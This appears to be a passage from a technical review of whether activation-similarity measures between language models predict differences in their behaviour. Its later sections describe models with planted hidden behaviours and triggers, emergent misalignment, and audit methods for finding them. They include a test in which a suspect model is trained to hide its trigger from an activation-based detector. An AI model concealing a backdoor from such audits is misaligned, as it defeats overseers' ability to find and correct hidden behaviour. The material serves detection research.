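Model families alone can make activation similarity correlate with output similarity. Models from one family often share training data, a tokenizer and sometimes starting weights, which tend to make both their activations and their outputs alike. For 20 models in four families of five, if the 40 pairs within families are closer than the other 150 pairs on both measures, the correlation is about 0.50. This is true even if the activation measure is useless for ranking the pairs within families or the pairs across them. Family membership alone would predict output similarity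 equally well. Calculating the correlation separately for each kind of pair avoids this problem.

A correlation also gives little idea of how a measure fails, so it helps to check the measure's sensitivity (whether it changes when behaviour changes) and specificity (whether it stays the same when behaviour does). For example, an average lacks sensitivity if it hides a rare behaviour, and a distance lacks specificity if it grows because activations differ along a direction that no later layer uses.

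### Early tests on BERT

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt applied both checks to the layers of BERT in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021). To test specificity, they compared copies of the model trained from different random starting weights. These copies tend to make similar predictions, so the same layer in two copies should score as similar.

One popular measure, projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), failed this check. It finds the directions along which two sets of activations correlate best and takes a weighted average of the correlations. PWCCA placed layer 7 of one copy further from layer 7 of the other copy than from any other layer of its own copy. CKA placed it closer to the other copy's layer 7 than to layers 4 and 10 of its own copy.

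The sensitivity test deleted principal components from the last layer's activations, starting with those of the lowest variance, and trained a linear classifier to judge the sentiment of sentences from what was left. A deletion counted as detectable once the distance from the intact activations exceeded the baseline distance between copies of the model with different starting weights.

| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Classifier accuracy by then |
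|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

The classifier was right 80% of the time with all the components, compared with 50% for guessing. It had lost more than half of that advantage by the time CKA registered a change. CKA depends mostly on the directions with the highest variance. Raw cosine similarity and Wasserstein distance often do too, so they may share this weakness.

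Ding and colleagues also built a larger benchmark based on rank correlations. From each set of activations, they took the most accurate as the reference, then correlated the others' distance from it with how much less accurate they were. They chose the most accurate because two poor models can make different mistakes, and so be far apart despite having the same accuracy. The Procrustes distance performed consistently well across 30,480 examples. On one set of models, no measure predicted accuracy on unfamiliar data significantly better than chance.

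With one reference, each of the other items appears in only one pair, which removes some but not all of the dependence between pairs. In one test, for example, 120 sets of activations came from the 12 layers of only ten models.

Accuracy is also a coarse measure of behaviour, because two models with equal accuracy can give different answers. The tests on layers measured the accuracy of a newly trained classifier, which shows what information the activations contain but not how the model's own later layers use it.

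### Output differences in ReSi

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), a later benchmark, compares models by their individual answers. It tested 24 activation measures on language, image and graph networks. The language models were BERT, the related ALBERT and the newer SmolLM2-1.7B, all fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews or the logical relation between two sentences.

The tests based on predictions used ten models per dataset, trained identically except for the random seed. They compared the last-layer activations of each pair of models and correlated the results with three differences in behaviour: the gap in accuracy, the share of inputs on which the models chose different answers, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Jensen–Shannon divergence is a symmetric variant of KL divergence that compares each model's probabilities with the average of the two.

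Other tests grouped models by their training data and checked whether a measure placed models from the same group closer together. For example, some groups were trained on random labels, and others on texts with a planted clue to the right answer. Like the domain labels in *Delta Activations*, these groups reflect how the models were trained, not directly what they output.

The table below shows some of the published results for BERT on film reviews. The middle two columns are rank correlations, where positive values mean agreement. In the last two columns, 1 means the measure separated the groups perfectly.

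| Measure | Output divergence | Accuracy gap | Random labels | Planted clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour overlap, with order | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| Neighbour overlap | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Distance correlation | 0.51 | −0.10 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| Cosine after a rotation | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| CKA | 0.48 | −0.06 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Procrustes | 0.40 | −0.14 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
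| PWCCA | −0.32 | −0.33 | 0.27 | 0.32 |

Distance correlation works like CKA but starts from tables of distances between texts instead of dot products.

Several measures correlate moderately with the differences in output, but even a correlation of 0.56 explains less than a third of the variance in the ranking. PWCCA correlates negatively with these differences. None of the measures in the table predicts the gap in accuracy well, probably because models that differ only in seed have similar accuracy and differ mainly in which sentences they get wrong.

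CKA ranked first overall on the language tests, but eighth on images and eleventh on graphs. Klabunde and colleagues recommend distance correlation for researchers who care most about output differences between language models. The table shows why a single overall ranking is of limited use. Neighbour overlap agreed best with BERT's outputs but was poor at separating the models trained on random labels, which a rotated cosine separated almost perfectly.

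Small choices in preparing the data also affect the scores. The Procrustes score in the table comes from activations rescaled to the same overall size. Without rescaling, the correlation with output divergence rises from 0.40 to 0.49, and the score on random labels rises from 0.49 to 0.86. The size of the activations therefore seems to carry information about training that rescaling removes.

Model family cannot explain these results, since the models differ only in seed. But the pairs share models, so they are not independent. Correlations with the accuracy gap are reported as significant from about 0.30, the threshold for 45 independent pairs, and some might not remain significant in a test that shuffles whole models. Models that differ only in seed also behave quite similarly, and a narrow range of behaviour tends to lower correlations. A more varied set of models might give higher correlations,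 but model family could then explain them.

ReSi also leaves out Gaussian KL, Wasserstein distance and MMD, three of the four measures that matter most here. It includes a form of the fourth, cosine similarity. Its language models classify inputs into two or three labels, a much simpler output than a probability for every token in a vocabulary.

### Changed answers with CKA near 1

Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, offers a test of sensitivity on larger models. In *Bias Similarity Measurement*, Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr (2026) compared 30 models from the LLaMA, Gemma, GPT and Gemini families on more than a million questions designed to expose social biases. For some open models, they also computed the CKA between the base and tuned versions. They draw conclusions about tuning only from comparisons within model families, because models from different companies also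 differ in architecture and training data.

One of their datasets, BBQ, includes questions about ambiguous situations, with three possible answers: a stereotyped one, an anti-stereotyped one and "unknown", which is the fair choice. The flip rate is the share of the base model's biased answers, of either kind, that become "unknown" after tuning. It exceeded 50% for some Gemma models, yet the average CKA between matching layers was at least 0.94 for all five pairs reported.

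Jeong and colleagues conclude that tuning mainly changes how the models answer and leaves most of their internal representations intact. The high CKA values only weakly support this, because CKA similarity also stayed high when most of BERT's principal components were removed. The later layers also changed more than the earlier ones, which an average over layers partly hides.

The order of the CKA values is more informative than their size:

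| Model, base and tuned | Average CKA | Order by flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.941 | Highest |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.972 | 2 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 0.973 | 3 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.981 | 4 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 0.991 | Lowest |

Pairs with lower CKA have higher flip rates, and the order is the same for questions about gender, nationality, ethnicity and religion. Five pairs would fall in this order by chance one time in 120. CKA may therefore track changes in behaviour quite well even when it stays close to 1. However, five pairs is a small sample, and two of the CKA values differ by only 0.001.

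Different output measures also gave conflicting results for the same tuning. LLaMA 3.2 3B had a high flip rate, which suggests a fairer model. But its average bias score on ambiguous questions rose from 12.0 to 15.7, on a scale where 0 is neutral and 100 is fully stereotyped, because tuning replaced anti-stereotyped answers with "unknown" more often than it replaced stereotyped ones. GPT-4o mini often answered "unknown" on BBQ but leaned towards female answers on another dataset that offered only two people to choose from. An activation distance is therefore unlikely to agree with all of these measures.

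### Predicting how well models will merge

Some researchers use similarity to predict how a model will behave before they create it. *SimMerge* concerns merging, which combines the weights of two models fine-tuned from the same base into one model intended to have the skills of both. The weights can be combined in several ways, such as simple averaging, and the best method varies between merges. Across 240 merges, the three methods studied came first in 96, 88 and 56 cases.

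The researchers trained a small network to predict the best merging method from measurements taken before the merge. These included output KL, the cosine similarity of activations and of attention patterns, and distances between the weights. They scored a merged model by the share it recovered of the performance gap between the specialist in a task and the other model in the merge. The methods the network chose recovered 65.0% of the gap on average, compared with 41.8% for the best single method. The same network, trained only on merges of 7-billion-parameter models, also chose well for models with 111 billion parameters.

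This is good evidence that similarity measurements help predict behaviour. But the main results use all the measurements together, so they do not show how much the activations added to output KL. Some of the gain may also come from knowing the task. The best method differed between code, mathematics, multilingual questions and retrieval, and choosing the best one for each task in hindsight would have recovered about 53% of the gap. The outcome is also the quality of the merged model, not how similarly the original models behave.

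### Words and contexts within one model

Comparing words, prompts or personas within one model removes differences in model family and coordinates, so it can show more directly whether distances between activations reflect behaviour.

*From Associations to Activations* compares words. Eight instruction-tuned models did two tasks with the same 5,000 nouns, for more than 17.5 million trials in total. In the forced-choice task, a model saw a noun with 16 candidates and picked the two most closely related to it. Each noun needed 313 trials so that every other noun appeared once as a candidate. In the free-association task, the model named five words related to the noun, 126 times for each noun.

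Two nouns were behaviourally similar if they drew similar responses. The study compared these similarities with the centred cosines between the nouns' activations, averaging the correlations over models, layers and ways of prompting:

| What the study compared with a model's activations | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Activations of the other seven models | 0.74 |
| The model's own forced choices | 0.43 |
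| FastText, an older set of word vectors | 0.20 |
| The model's own free associations | 0.18 |
| Activations of BERT | 0.11 |

The activations are the same in every row, but their correlation with the model's behaviour is more than twice as high for forced choice as for free association. According to the study, this is because free association allows any word as a response, so two nouns often share few responses and their measured similarity is noisy. A low correlation between activations and behaviour can therefore result from measuring the behaviour poorly.

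A model's activations also resembled other models' activations much more than they resembled its own behaviour. Of the five nouns nearest to a given noun in a model's activations, about one was also among the five nearest in its forced choices, while two or three were among the five nearest in other models' activations. Noise in the behavioural data may explain part of this gap, but the gap also suggests that most language models share much of their arrangement of words. The shared part reveals little about how one model differs from the rest.

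Different word pairs can share a word, just as different model pairs can share a model, so the pairs are not independent. The study therefore fitted its regression for activation cosines on pairs drawn from 80% of the nouns and tested it on pairs drawn only from the remaining 20%. Adding behaviour to a regression that already used the other models' activations increased the proportion of variance explained slightly, by about 0.02.

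The layer where activations best matched forced choices depended on the prompt. It was about 30% of the way through the model when the prompt focused on the noun, and about 72% when the study instead averaged the noun's activations over 50 ordinary sentences.

In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) compared contexts instead of words. They wrote pairs of sentences that use one word in two senses, such as a muddy river bank and a bank that takes deposits. At each layer, they measured the cosine distance between the word's activations in the two sentences. They also used the logit lens, which multiplies the activations by the unembedding matrix to show what next token each layer would predict.

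The activations moved apart in the middle layers and partly came back together later:

| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

These are typical cosine distances for words with two unrelated meanings. Meanwhile, the KL divergence between the predictions kept rising with depth. In GPT-2 it averaged 2.1 nats in the early layers, 10.7 in the middle layers and 16.5 in the late layers.

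The late activations still encoded the difference in meaning. When Scott and colleagues replaced the word's late-layer activation in one sentence with its activation from the other, the ten most likely next tokens overlapped by about 95% with those for the source sentence. Some of this overlap is expected, because the prediction at that position is computed from the inserted activation and few layers remain to change it. But the result confirms that a shrinking cosine distance need not mean that the model treats two inputs more alike.

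The rising divergence is harder to interpret. The researchers kept only word pairs whose predictions differed by at least 0.5 nats, so a large difference at the end was guaranteed. Their method, as described, also multiplies the activations by the unembedding without normalising them first. Activations tend to grow longer with depth, which would make the logits larger and the predictions more certain, so even a modest difference in direction could produce a very large divergence. GPT-2's late-layer average of 16.5 nats is not far below the maximum of roughly 23 nats that the study's smoothing of small probabilities allows. The cosine distance between logits, which ignores their size, fell in the late layers of Llama and Qwen, as did the cosine distance between activations.

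The study also compares averages at different layers, so it does not test whether, within a layer, word pairs with more distant activations have more different predictions. The two comparisons could easily give different results, because anisotropy changes from layer to layer and shifts all the cosines at once.

### Several distances on the same data

*Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation* (2025) comes closest to comparing all four measures, but it covers only three and does not use activations. It compares tasks through ablation masks, which mark parts of a network to switch off. KL divergence and Wasserstein distance between the distributions of masks correlated at 0.73, and Wasserstein distance and cosine similarity at 0.89. Wasserstein distance takes into account how many entries two masks share, while KL divergence does not. These correlations show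 how far the measures agree with each other, but not whether any of them agrees with outputs.

Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model*, compared texts using residual stream activations from one model, Gemma 3 27B. The texts were 51 short descriptions of depression that psychiatrists had sorted into three groups, for mood, physical symptoms and suicidality. The researchers treated each text's token activations as a cloud of points and computed the distance between every pair of texts in four ways.

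They then measured how well each distance separated the groups, using the ratio of variation between groups to variation within them. For each distance, they used the best layer, excluding layers where the groups differed in spread, because unequal spread alone can raise the ratio.

| Distance between two texts | Original activations | Activations scaled to unit length |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance between means | 6.91 | 3.66 |
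| Energy distance | 6.49 | 5.77 |
| Cosine distance between means | 6.35 | 6.37 |
| Earth mover's (Wasserstein) distance | 2.83 | 2.47 |

All eight ratios were significant in a test that shuffled the labels of whole texts, which accounts for each text appearing in many pairs.

Comparing whole clouds of activations was no better than comparing their means. The low ratio for Wasserstein distance may be due to its finite-sample floor, since a short text gives few points in 5,376 dimensions. Energy distance subtracts the distances within each text, which removes much of this effect. The ranking of the measures depends on the task. In Chen and colleagues' reinforcement-learning experiment, W1 did slightly better than MMD, and cosine distance between means did worst.

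Zhu and colleagues evaluated the distances against the psychiatrists' labels rather than Gemma's responses, so a distance could separate the three groups well even if Gemma responded to all of them in the same way.

*PersonaManifold* (Xu, Xu and Wu, 2026) tested whether distances between activations correspond to differences in behaviour by comparing personas within a model. The researchers asked three models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, to imitate people from about 2,000 descriptions, such as a paediatrician who avoids conflict. Each persona answered 40 questions. For each answer, the researchers recorded the activation at the last token and subtracted the activation recorded without a persona. They then averaged the results into one vector per persona.

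The behavioural standard came from the personas' answers to 150 different questions about what they would do in various situations. The behavioural distance between two personas combined their disagreement on multiple-choice questions with the distance between embeddings of their open answers. The researchers used these distances to form 10,000 triplets. Each contained one persona, another from the 5% that behaved most like it, and a third from the 20% that behaved least like it. An activation distance passed a triplet if it placed the similar persona closer to the first than the dissimilar one, so guessing would score 50%.

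| Distance between activations | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 61.5% | 61.0% | 60.1% |
| Euclidean | 62.1% | 61.5% | 60.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 64.3% | 63.9% | 63.0% |
| Geodesic | 68.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |

The Mahalanobis distance measures the gap between two vectors in standard deviations, so it is the closest of these to Gaussian KL. It beats Euclidean distance by about two points, which suggests that giving more weight to low-variance directions helps slightly, at least for personas. The geodesic distance also scales directions by their variance, but locally, and it adds up short steps through neighbouring personas instead of going straight across empty space.

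All of these scores are low for such an easy test. The dissimilar persona was always at least three times as far away in behaviour as the similar one, and people agreed with at least 85% of the triplets, but cosine similarity got nearly two in five wrong. Cosine scored only 59.8% for Llama when Xu and colleagues used the multiple-choice answers alone, so errors in the text embeddings cannot be the main reason. A more likely reason is that one average vector per persona loses most of what the persona does in particular situations.

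## Comparing fine-tuned models with their base

A distance between two models' activations is most likely to reflect behaviour when one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other. The two models largely share coordinates and a tokenizer, so researchers can compare both activations and next-token probabilities directly. If they did the fine-tuning themselves, they also know what they trained into the model and can test whether the activations reveal it.

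### Grouping models by their activation changes

The Delta Activations method of Xu and colleagues represents each fine-tuned model $f$ by its average change from the base model over $N$ probe prompts:

$$v_f=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\big(h_f(x_i)-h_{\text{base}}(x_i)\big),$$

where $h$ is the last-layer activation at the last token. The prompts contain no real task because a model with nothing specific to do sometimes falls back on its specialism. Given such a prompt, a copy of Llama fine-tuned on code began writing a function to test for prime numbers.

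The 45 models formed three pools of 15, one for each base model, with three models per domain in each pool. Every model learned from a different set of 3,000 examples. The silhouette score of a model is

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

where $a$ is its average distance to the other models from its domain and $b$ is its average distance to the models of the nearest other domain. If $a$ is 2 and $b$ is 5, the score is 0.6.

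| What represents the model | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in activations | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Change in logits | – | – | – | 0.51 |
| Embedded outputs | 0.22 | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Weights added by fine-tuning | −0.04 | −0.06 | −0.03 | −0.04 |

The layer, token and prompts all affect the average score:

| Choice | Silhouette scores |
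|---|---|
| Layer | One third of the way through 0.51, half 0.61, two thirds 0.64, last 0.61 |
| Token | First 0.22, middle 0.39, last 0.61, weighted average of all 0.64 |
| Content of the prompts | Empty instructions 0.61, Wikipedia text 0.44, questions from the domains 0.42 |
| Number of prompts | One 0.57, five 0.61, twenty 0.61 |

Questions from the domains gave worse groups than any other content. Xu and colleagues suggest that such questions suppress each model's specialism. Presumably a medical question produces medical activations in every model, so the medical models stand out less.

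The silhouette score measures how well the distances between models match their training domains, which can differ from how similarly the models behave. The average score fell to 0.38 when the three models in each domain were trained with learning rates up to 40 times apart. Two models that learned from similar data may well behave differently if one has barely changed and the other has changed a lot. A large distance between them would then be correct, but it would still lower the score.

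The method also groups models by training data when the domains are less distinct. With five kinds of instruction data, such as conversations and step-by-step reasoning, it scored 0.41, compared with 0.08 for embedded outputs. With three datasets of preferences between answers, it scored 0.93.

Xu and colleagues also report that the changes from fine-tuning on different tasks are additive. The change in a model fine-tuned on mathematics and commonsense questions together had a similarity of 0.65 to the sum of the two separate changes, compared with 0.58 to the mathematics change alone. For mathematics and code, the sum was only slightly closer than one of the separate changes, at 0.73 compared with 0.70.

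In one experiment that measured performance, the distances were somewhat useful for choosing which models to merge. Xu and colleagues used an existing method that merges 20 fine-tuned models, chosen at random from about 200, to solve a new task. With random selection, accuracy over 26 tasks was 34.3%. They then estimated each task's activation change by fine-tuning on a few examples. Accuracy rose to 36.3% when they made sure the 20 models included the one whose activation change was closest to the task's. Using the 20 closest models lowered accuracy to 30.3%, perhaps because similar models interfere with each other when merged.

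### Reading the training topic from unrelated text

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* examines what fine-tuning changes in a model's activations. The researchers ran 10,000 ordinary texts through the base and fine-tuned models and averaged the difference between their middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens. They interpreted the resulting vectors in two main ways. They inserted a vector into a prompt made of repeated words and recorded which tokens the model predicted next. They also added a vector to the fine-tuned model's activations while it wrote, which exaggerates whatever the training added.

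For a model trained to prefer cats, the predicted tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking produced something like a cake recipe.

The researchers tested 33 models with planted behaviours. An AI agent that had the activation results and could ask the models five questions identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases, compared with 39% for an agent with 50 questions but no activations. Conversation was enough for some models, though, such as those that had learned a word-guessing game and readily revealed it.

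The trace also affects the model's predictions. When the researchers replaced the fine-tuned model's activation along the average difference with the base model's value, the model became worse at predicting its training texts. The same change made two of the three models tested better at predicting ordinary text. The researchers attribute this to overfitting. In their explanation, if every training text is about cakes, a constant push towards cakes lowers the training loss but doesn't help on other text.

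These results depend on the direction of the activation difference. The agent could have inferred from its length alone that the models differed, but not that one of them had learned about cakes.

### Do test models exaggerate the traces?

The same researchers warn that their models may be unrealistic. Training on a broader domain left a weaker trace, and ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, left little or no readable trace. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training texts substantially reduced the traces. In Llama 3.2 1B it removed them almost entirely, but the model also learned the false facts less well, so a weaker trace could simply reflect weaker behaviour.

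In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) compared seven training methods while holding behaviour roughly constant. They trained 61 small models, each with one of three harmless quirks: belief in false facts about baking, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They adjusted the amount of training so that models with the same base and quirk showed that quirk about equally often.

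The traces that quirks left in a model's activations varied greatly with how the model was trained. Activation oracles, language models that answer questions about another model's activations, identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average. Their accuracy was only 10.8% when Szablewski and colleagues had built the quirk into the preference data of the model's normal post-training, and 16.3% when the model had learned it by imitating another quirky model's answers. The researchers suggest that imitation leaves less of a trace because the training text is in the teacher's ordinary style, whereas specially written training data may look unnatural.

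Mixing in unrelated data was less reliable than the earlier study had suggested. With equal amounts of quirk-related and unrelated data, oracle accuracy fell substantially in two of eight comparisons, rose substantially in two and barely changed in four. The models had only about a billion parameters, so larger ones may differ. Even so, these results are strong evidence that two models can show a behaviour equally often yet have very different activation traces of it.

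Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, scored how readable the trace is, where 1 means that none of the tokens decoded from the activation difference relates to the fine-tuning. Models that had learned false baking facts from synthetic documents scored about 0.75 to 0.78. Models trained to have biases in medical reasoning, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients, scored at least 0.989 when their training data included nothing unrelated.

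Narrow training therefore does not always leave a readable trace in a model's activations. This may be because Wang and colleagues trained the medical models only on which answer to choose, so the models had no long medical texts to reproduce. There was almost no trace in the activations for general chat data to remove, and adding this data made the models' written reasoning easier to tell from the base model's in all six comparisons.

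Damage to a model can also make its quirk harder to find. Among 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, quirks were easier to read with the logit lens in those that kept more of their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76). An unrealistic test model can therefore make an activation method look either better or worse than it is.

### Searching for hidden behaviour

In activation-matched fine-tuning, Haselhorst and colleagues first train a clean model to imitate the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts, because comparing the suspect model directly with its base would also pick up the harmless changes from fine-tuning.

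They then calculate two scores for each test prompt, both summed over layers: the Euclidean distance between the two activations, and one minus their cosine. They express each group of prompts as a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the average group. For the model that quotes Voldemort to users obsessed with Harry Potter, two groups resembled the trigger without matching it:

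| Group of prompts | z-score, cosine | z-score, Euclidean |
|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter, without obsession | 6.16 | 3.24 |
| Obsession with a fictional franchise | 3.01 | 2.66 |

Haselhorst and colleagues attribute cosine's advantage to the matching step, which makes the activations similar in length but leaves some differences in direction. The Euclidean score may also do worse because activations grow longer with depth, which gives the last layers most of the weight.

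Euclidean distance sometimes worked better than cosine. For political censorship in Qwen2.5, the relevant group's z-score was 4.40 with Euclidean distance and 3.60 with cosine. Euclidean distance also ranked the relevant prompts better when the clean model came from a different family and its activations had to be mapped linearly into the suspect's coordinates. Both scores worked much less well in that case than with a clean model from the same family.

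In this method, the distance on a prompt can be large even when the model's behaviour on that prompt has not changed. The suspect model had learned to answer ordinary questions about Harry Potter normally, yet these questions had a z-score of 6.16. The z-score also became high within a few dozen training steps, before the model had learned to respond to the trigger reliably. The distance is therefore more useful for deciding where to look for changes in behaviour than for measuring their size.

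Searching the outputs without such guidance was difficult. Only one of the 512 texts that the suspect model generated without a prompt was about Harry Potter. The Euclidean score ranked it second, between two texts of meaningless arithmetic or digits.

Someone who knows the method might train the suspect to keep its activations close to the clean model's. In the strongest version Haselhorst and colleagues tried, the z-score fell from 3.24 to 0.91, but the model then responded to only 13% of triggers. They tested this on one hidden behaviour, so other behaviours may be easier to conceal.

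### Size against direction

A model's behaviour may not change in proportion to the change in its weights. Wang and colleagues scaled down the weight changes in a model trained to be biased about patients' age. Reducing the changes by 20% left the rate of biased answers about the same, but reducing them by 40% or more brought it below the study's threshold for a successfully trained bias. A measure of distance from the base model would presumably have fallen in both cases.

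Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the direction of a change in activations can matter more than its size. In subliminal learning, a "teacher" model instructed to love cats, for example, writes sequences of numbers. A "student" copy of the same original model often acquires the preference when fine-tuned on those numbers.

Blank and colleagues trained a student model on numbers generated by a teacher that had been instructed to have a preference. They compared the average change in the student's activations with the change that the instruction produced in the teacher's. The cosine similarity between the two changes rose during training, but it stayed at about 0.1 for a student whose teacher had no such instruction. Adding the student's change to the original model's activations produced the preference. Restoring the student's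 activations along that direction to their original value removed more than half of the preference.

They also added random vectors to the teacher's activations instead of giving it an instruction. The students still learned the direction, but showed no recognisable trait. A consistent shift in activations can therefore produce a clear preference or no change that a user would notice, depending on its direction.

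Researchers can sometimes choose a relevant direction before comparing models. In 2025, Runjin Chen and co-workers introduced persona vectors, which are differences between a model's activations under opposite instructions, such as to be evil or to be kind. They linked shifts along these vectors to emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow harmful data gives harmful answers to unrelated questions.

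Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the training data explain more than a general evil persona does. They measured the cosine distance between each test prompt and the average training prompt inside the original model. Unlike the other distances in this section, this one does not compare two models. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, prompts closer to the training data tended to receive more harmful answers after fine-tuning. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

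This correlation is for averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at the layer where it was strongest, so it is probably weaker for individual prompts. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) predicted alignment scores after fine-tuning for individual questions. The size of each question's activation along 150 directions before fine-tuning explained 20% to 50% of the variance in these scores. They also found that fine-tuning shifted the activations on training and test prompts in similar directions.

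Distance worked much worse when the prompts differed only in wording. Li and colleagues paraphrased eight questions or added random tokens to the end of them, which could change how harmful the answers were. They compared distance with two directions. The first was an existing "misalignment direction", based on the difference between the fine-tuned model's activations for harmful and harmless answers. They fitted the second by ridge regression on the original model's activations, to predict how harmful the fine-tuned model's answers to 822 other prompts would be.

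| Model and training data | Change to the prompt | Distance | Misalignment direction | Fitted direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, bad medical advice | Random tokens | −0.06 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, bad medical advice | Paraphrase | −0.23 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B, insecure code | Random tokens | −0.10 | −0.06 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3 27B, insecure code | Paraphrase | −0.03 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
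| Qwen3.5 27B, insecure code | Random tokens | −0.12 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3.5 27B, insecure code | Paraphrase | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.33 |

These values are correlations with the harmfulness of the answers. A distance that predicts harmfulness well would have a strongly negative correlation, while a direction that predicts it well would have a strongly positive one. By this standard, the fitted direction was the best predictor in every row.

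The comparison favours the fitted direction, which has thousands of adjustable numbers and uses answers from the fine-tuned model. Distance has no adjustable numbers and doesn't use those answers, so researchers can calculate it before any fine-tuning. But the eight questions were not among the 822 prompts used for fitting, so overfitting cannot easily explain the fitted direction's advantage. More likely, a single distance leaves out information that matters for behaviour.

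The choice of distance can reverse the sign of the correlation with harmfulness. In Gemma 3 fine-tuned on insecure code, the activations had an average length of about 62,000 and pointed in nearly the same direction, so Euclidean distance mostly measured differences in length. It correlated positively with harmfulness, while cosine distance correlated negatively.

A direction found in one fine-tuned model may not work in another. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the misalignment directions from medical and financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, but the average was −0.04 for those from medical advice and insecure code. In the model fine-tuned on medical advice, removing its own direction reduced harmful answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction raised them to 15.3%.

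Li and colleagues also tested the persona explanation by instructing the original models to be evil. With this instruction, distance from the training data had an average correlation of −0.08 with harmfulness, compared with −0.75 for fine-tuned versions of the same four models. But the correlations for the instructed models ranged from −0.66 to 0.69, so strong correlations in opposite directions offset each other in the average. The result is good evidence that fine-tuning differs from a simple instruction to be evil, but it does not rule out a persona that depends on the prompt.

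### Finding differences from outputs alone

Comparing the models' answers may be a simpler way to find out how behaviour has changed. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) collected two models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts and tried two ways to describe the differences. In the simpler one, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, and software groups similar differences and summarises each group as a hypothesis. The other passes the answers through a separate reader model with a sparse autoencoder and looks for features that are active more often in one model's answers than in the other's.

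A language model then judged the hypotheses on 500 new prompts, recording how often each described behaviour appeared and how often the hypothesis was right about which model showed it. The two methods did about equally well. The simpler method gave more general descriptions, such as greater use of tables, while the autoencoder method tended to pick out particular symbols.

Both methods revealed that a version of Qwen2.5 7B fine-tuned on risky financial advice gave harmful advice. The simpler method's hypothesis applied to only 3.4% of the new prompts, but it correctly identified the model in all of those cases. The simpler method also showed that the fine-tuned model's answers were shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. Both methods also revealed undocumented formatting changes between two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights are not public.

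These results suggest that the agents without access to activations in the study of narrow fine-tuning were a weak baseline. Those agents could ask at most 50 questions, whereas Kempf and colleagues compared 1,000 pairs of answers. The results do not show that outputs are as informative as activations, because neither method used the activations of the models under comparison.

Comparing outputs did not reveal that a version of Gemma 2 9B had been fine-tuned to assume the user was female. Both methods found only side effects, such as shorter and less detailed answers. Few of the 1,000 prompts called for answers that would reveal the assumption, and the model never stated it. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals might have revealed the assumption, but they did not test this.
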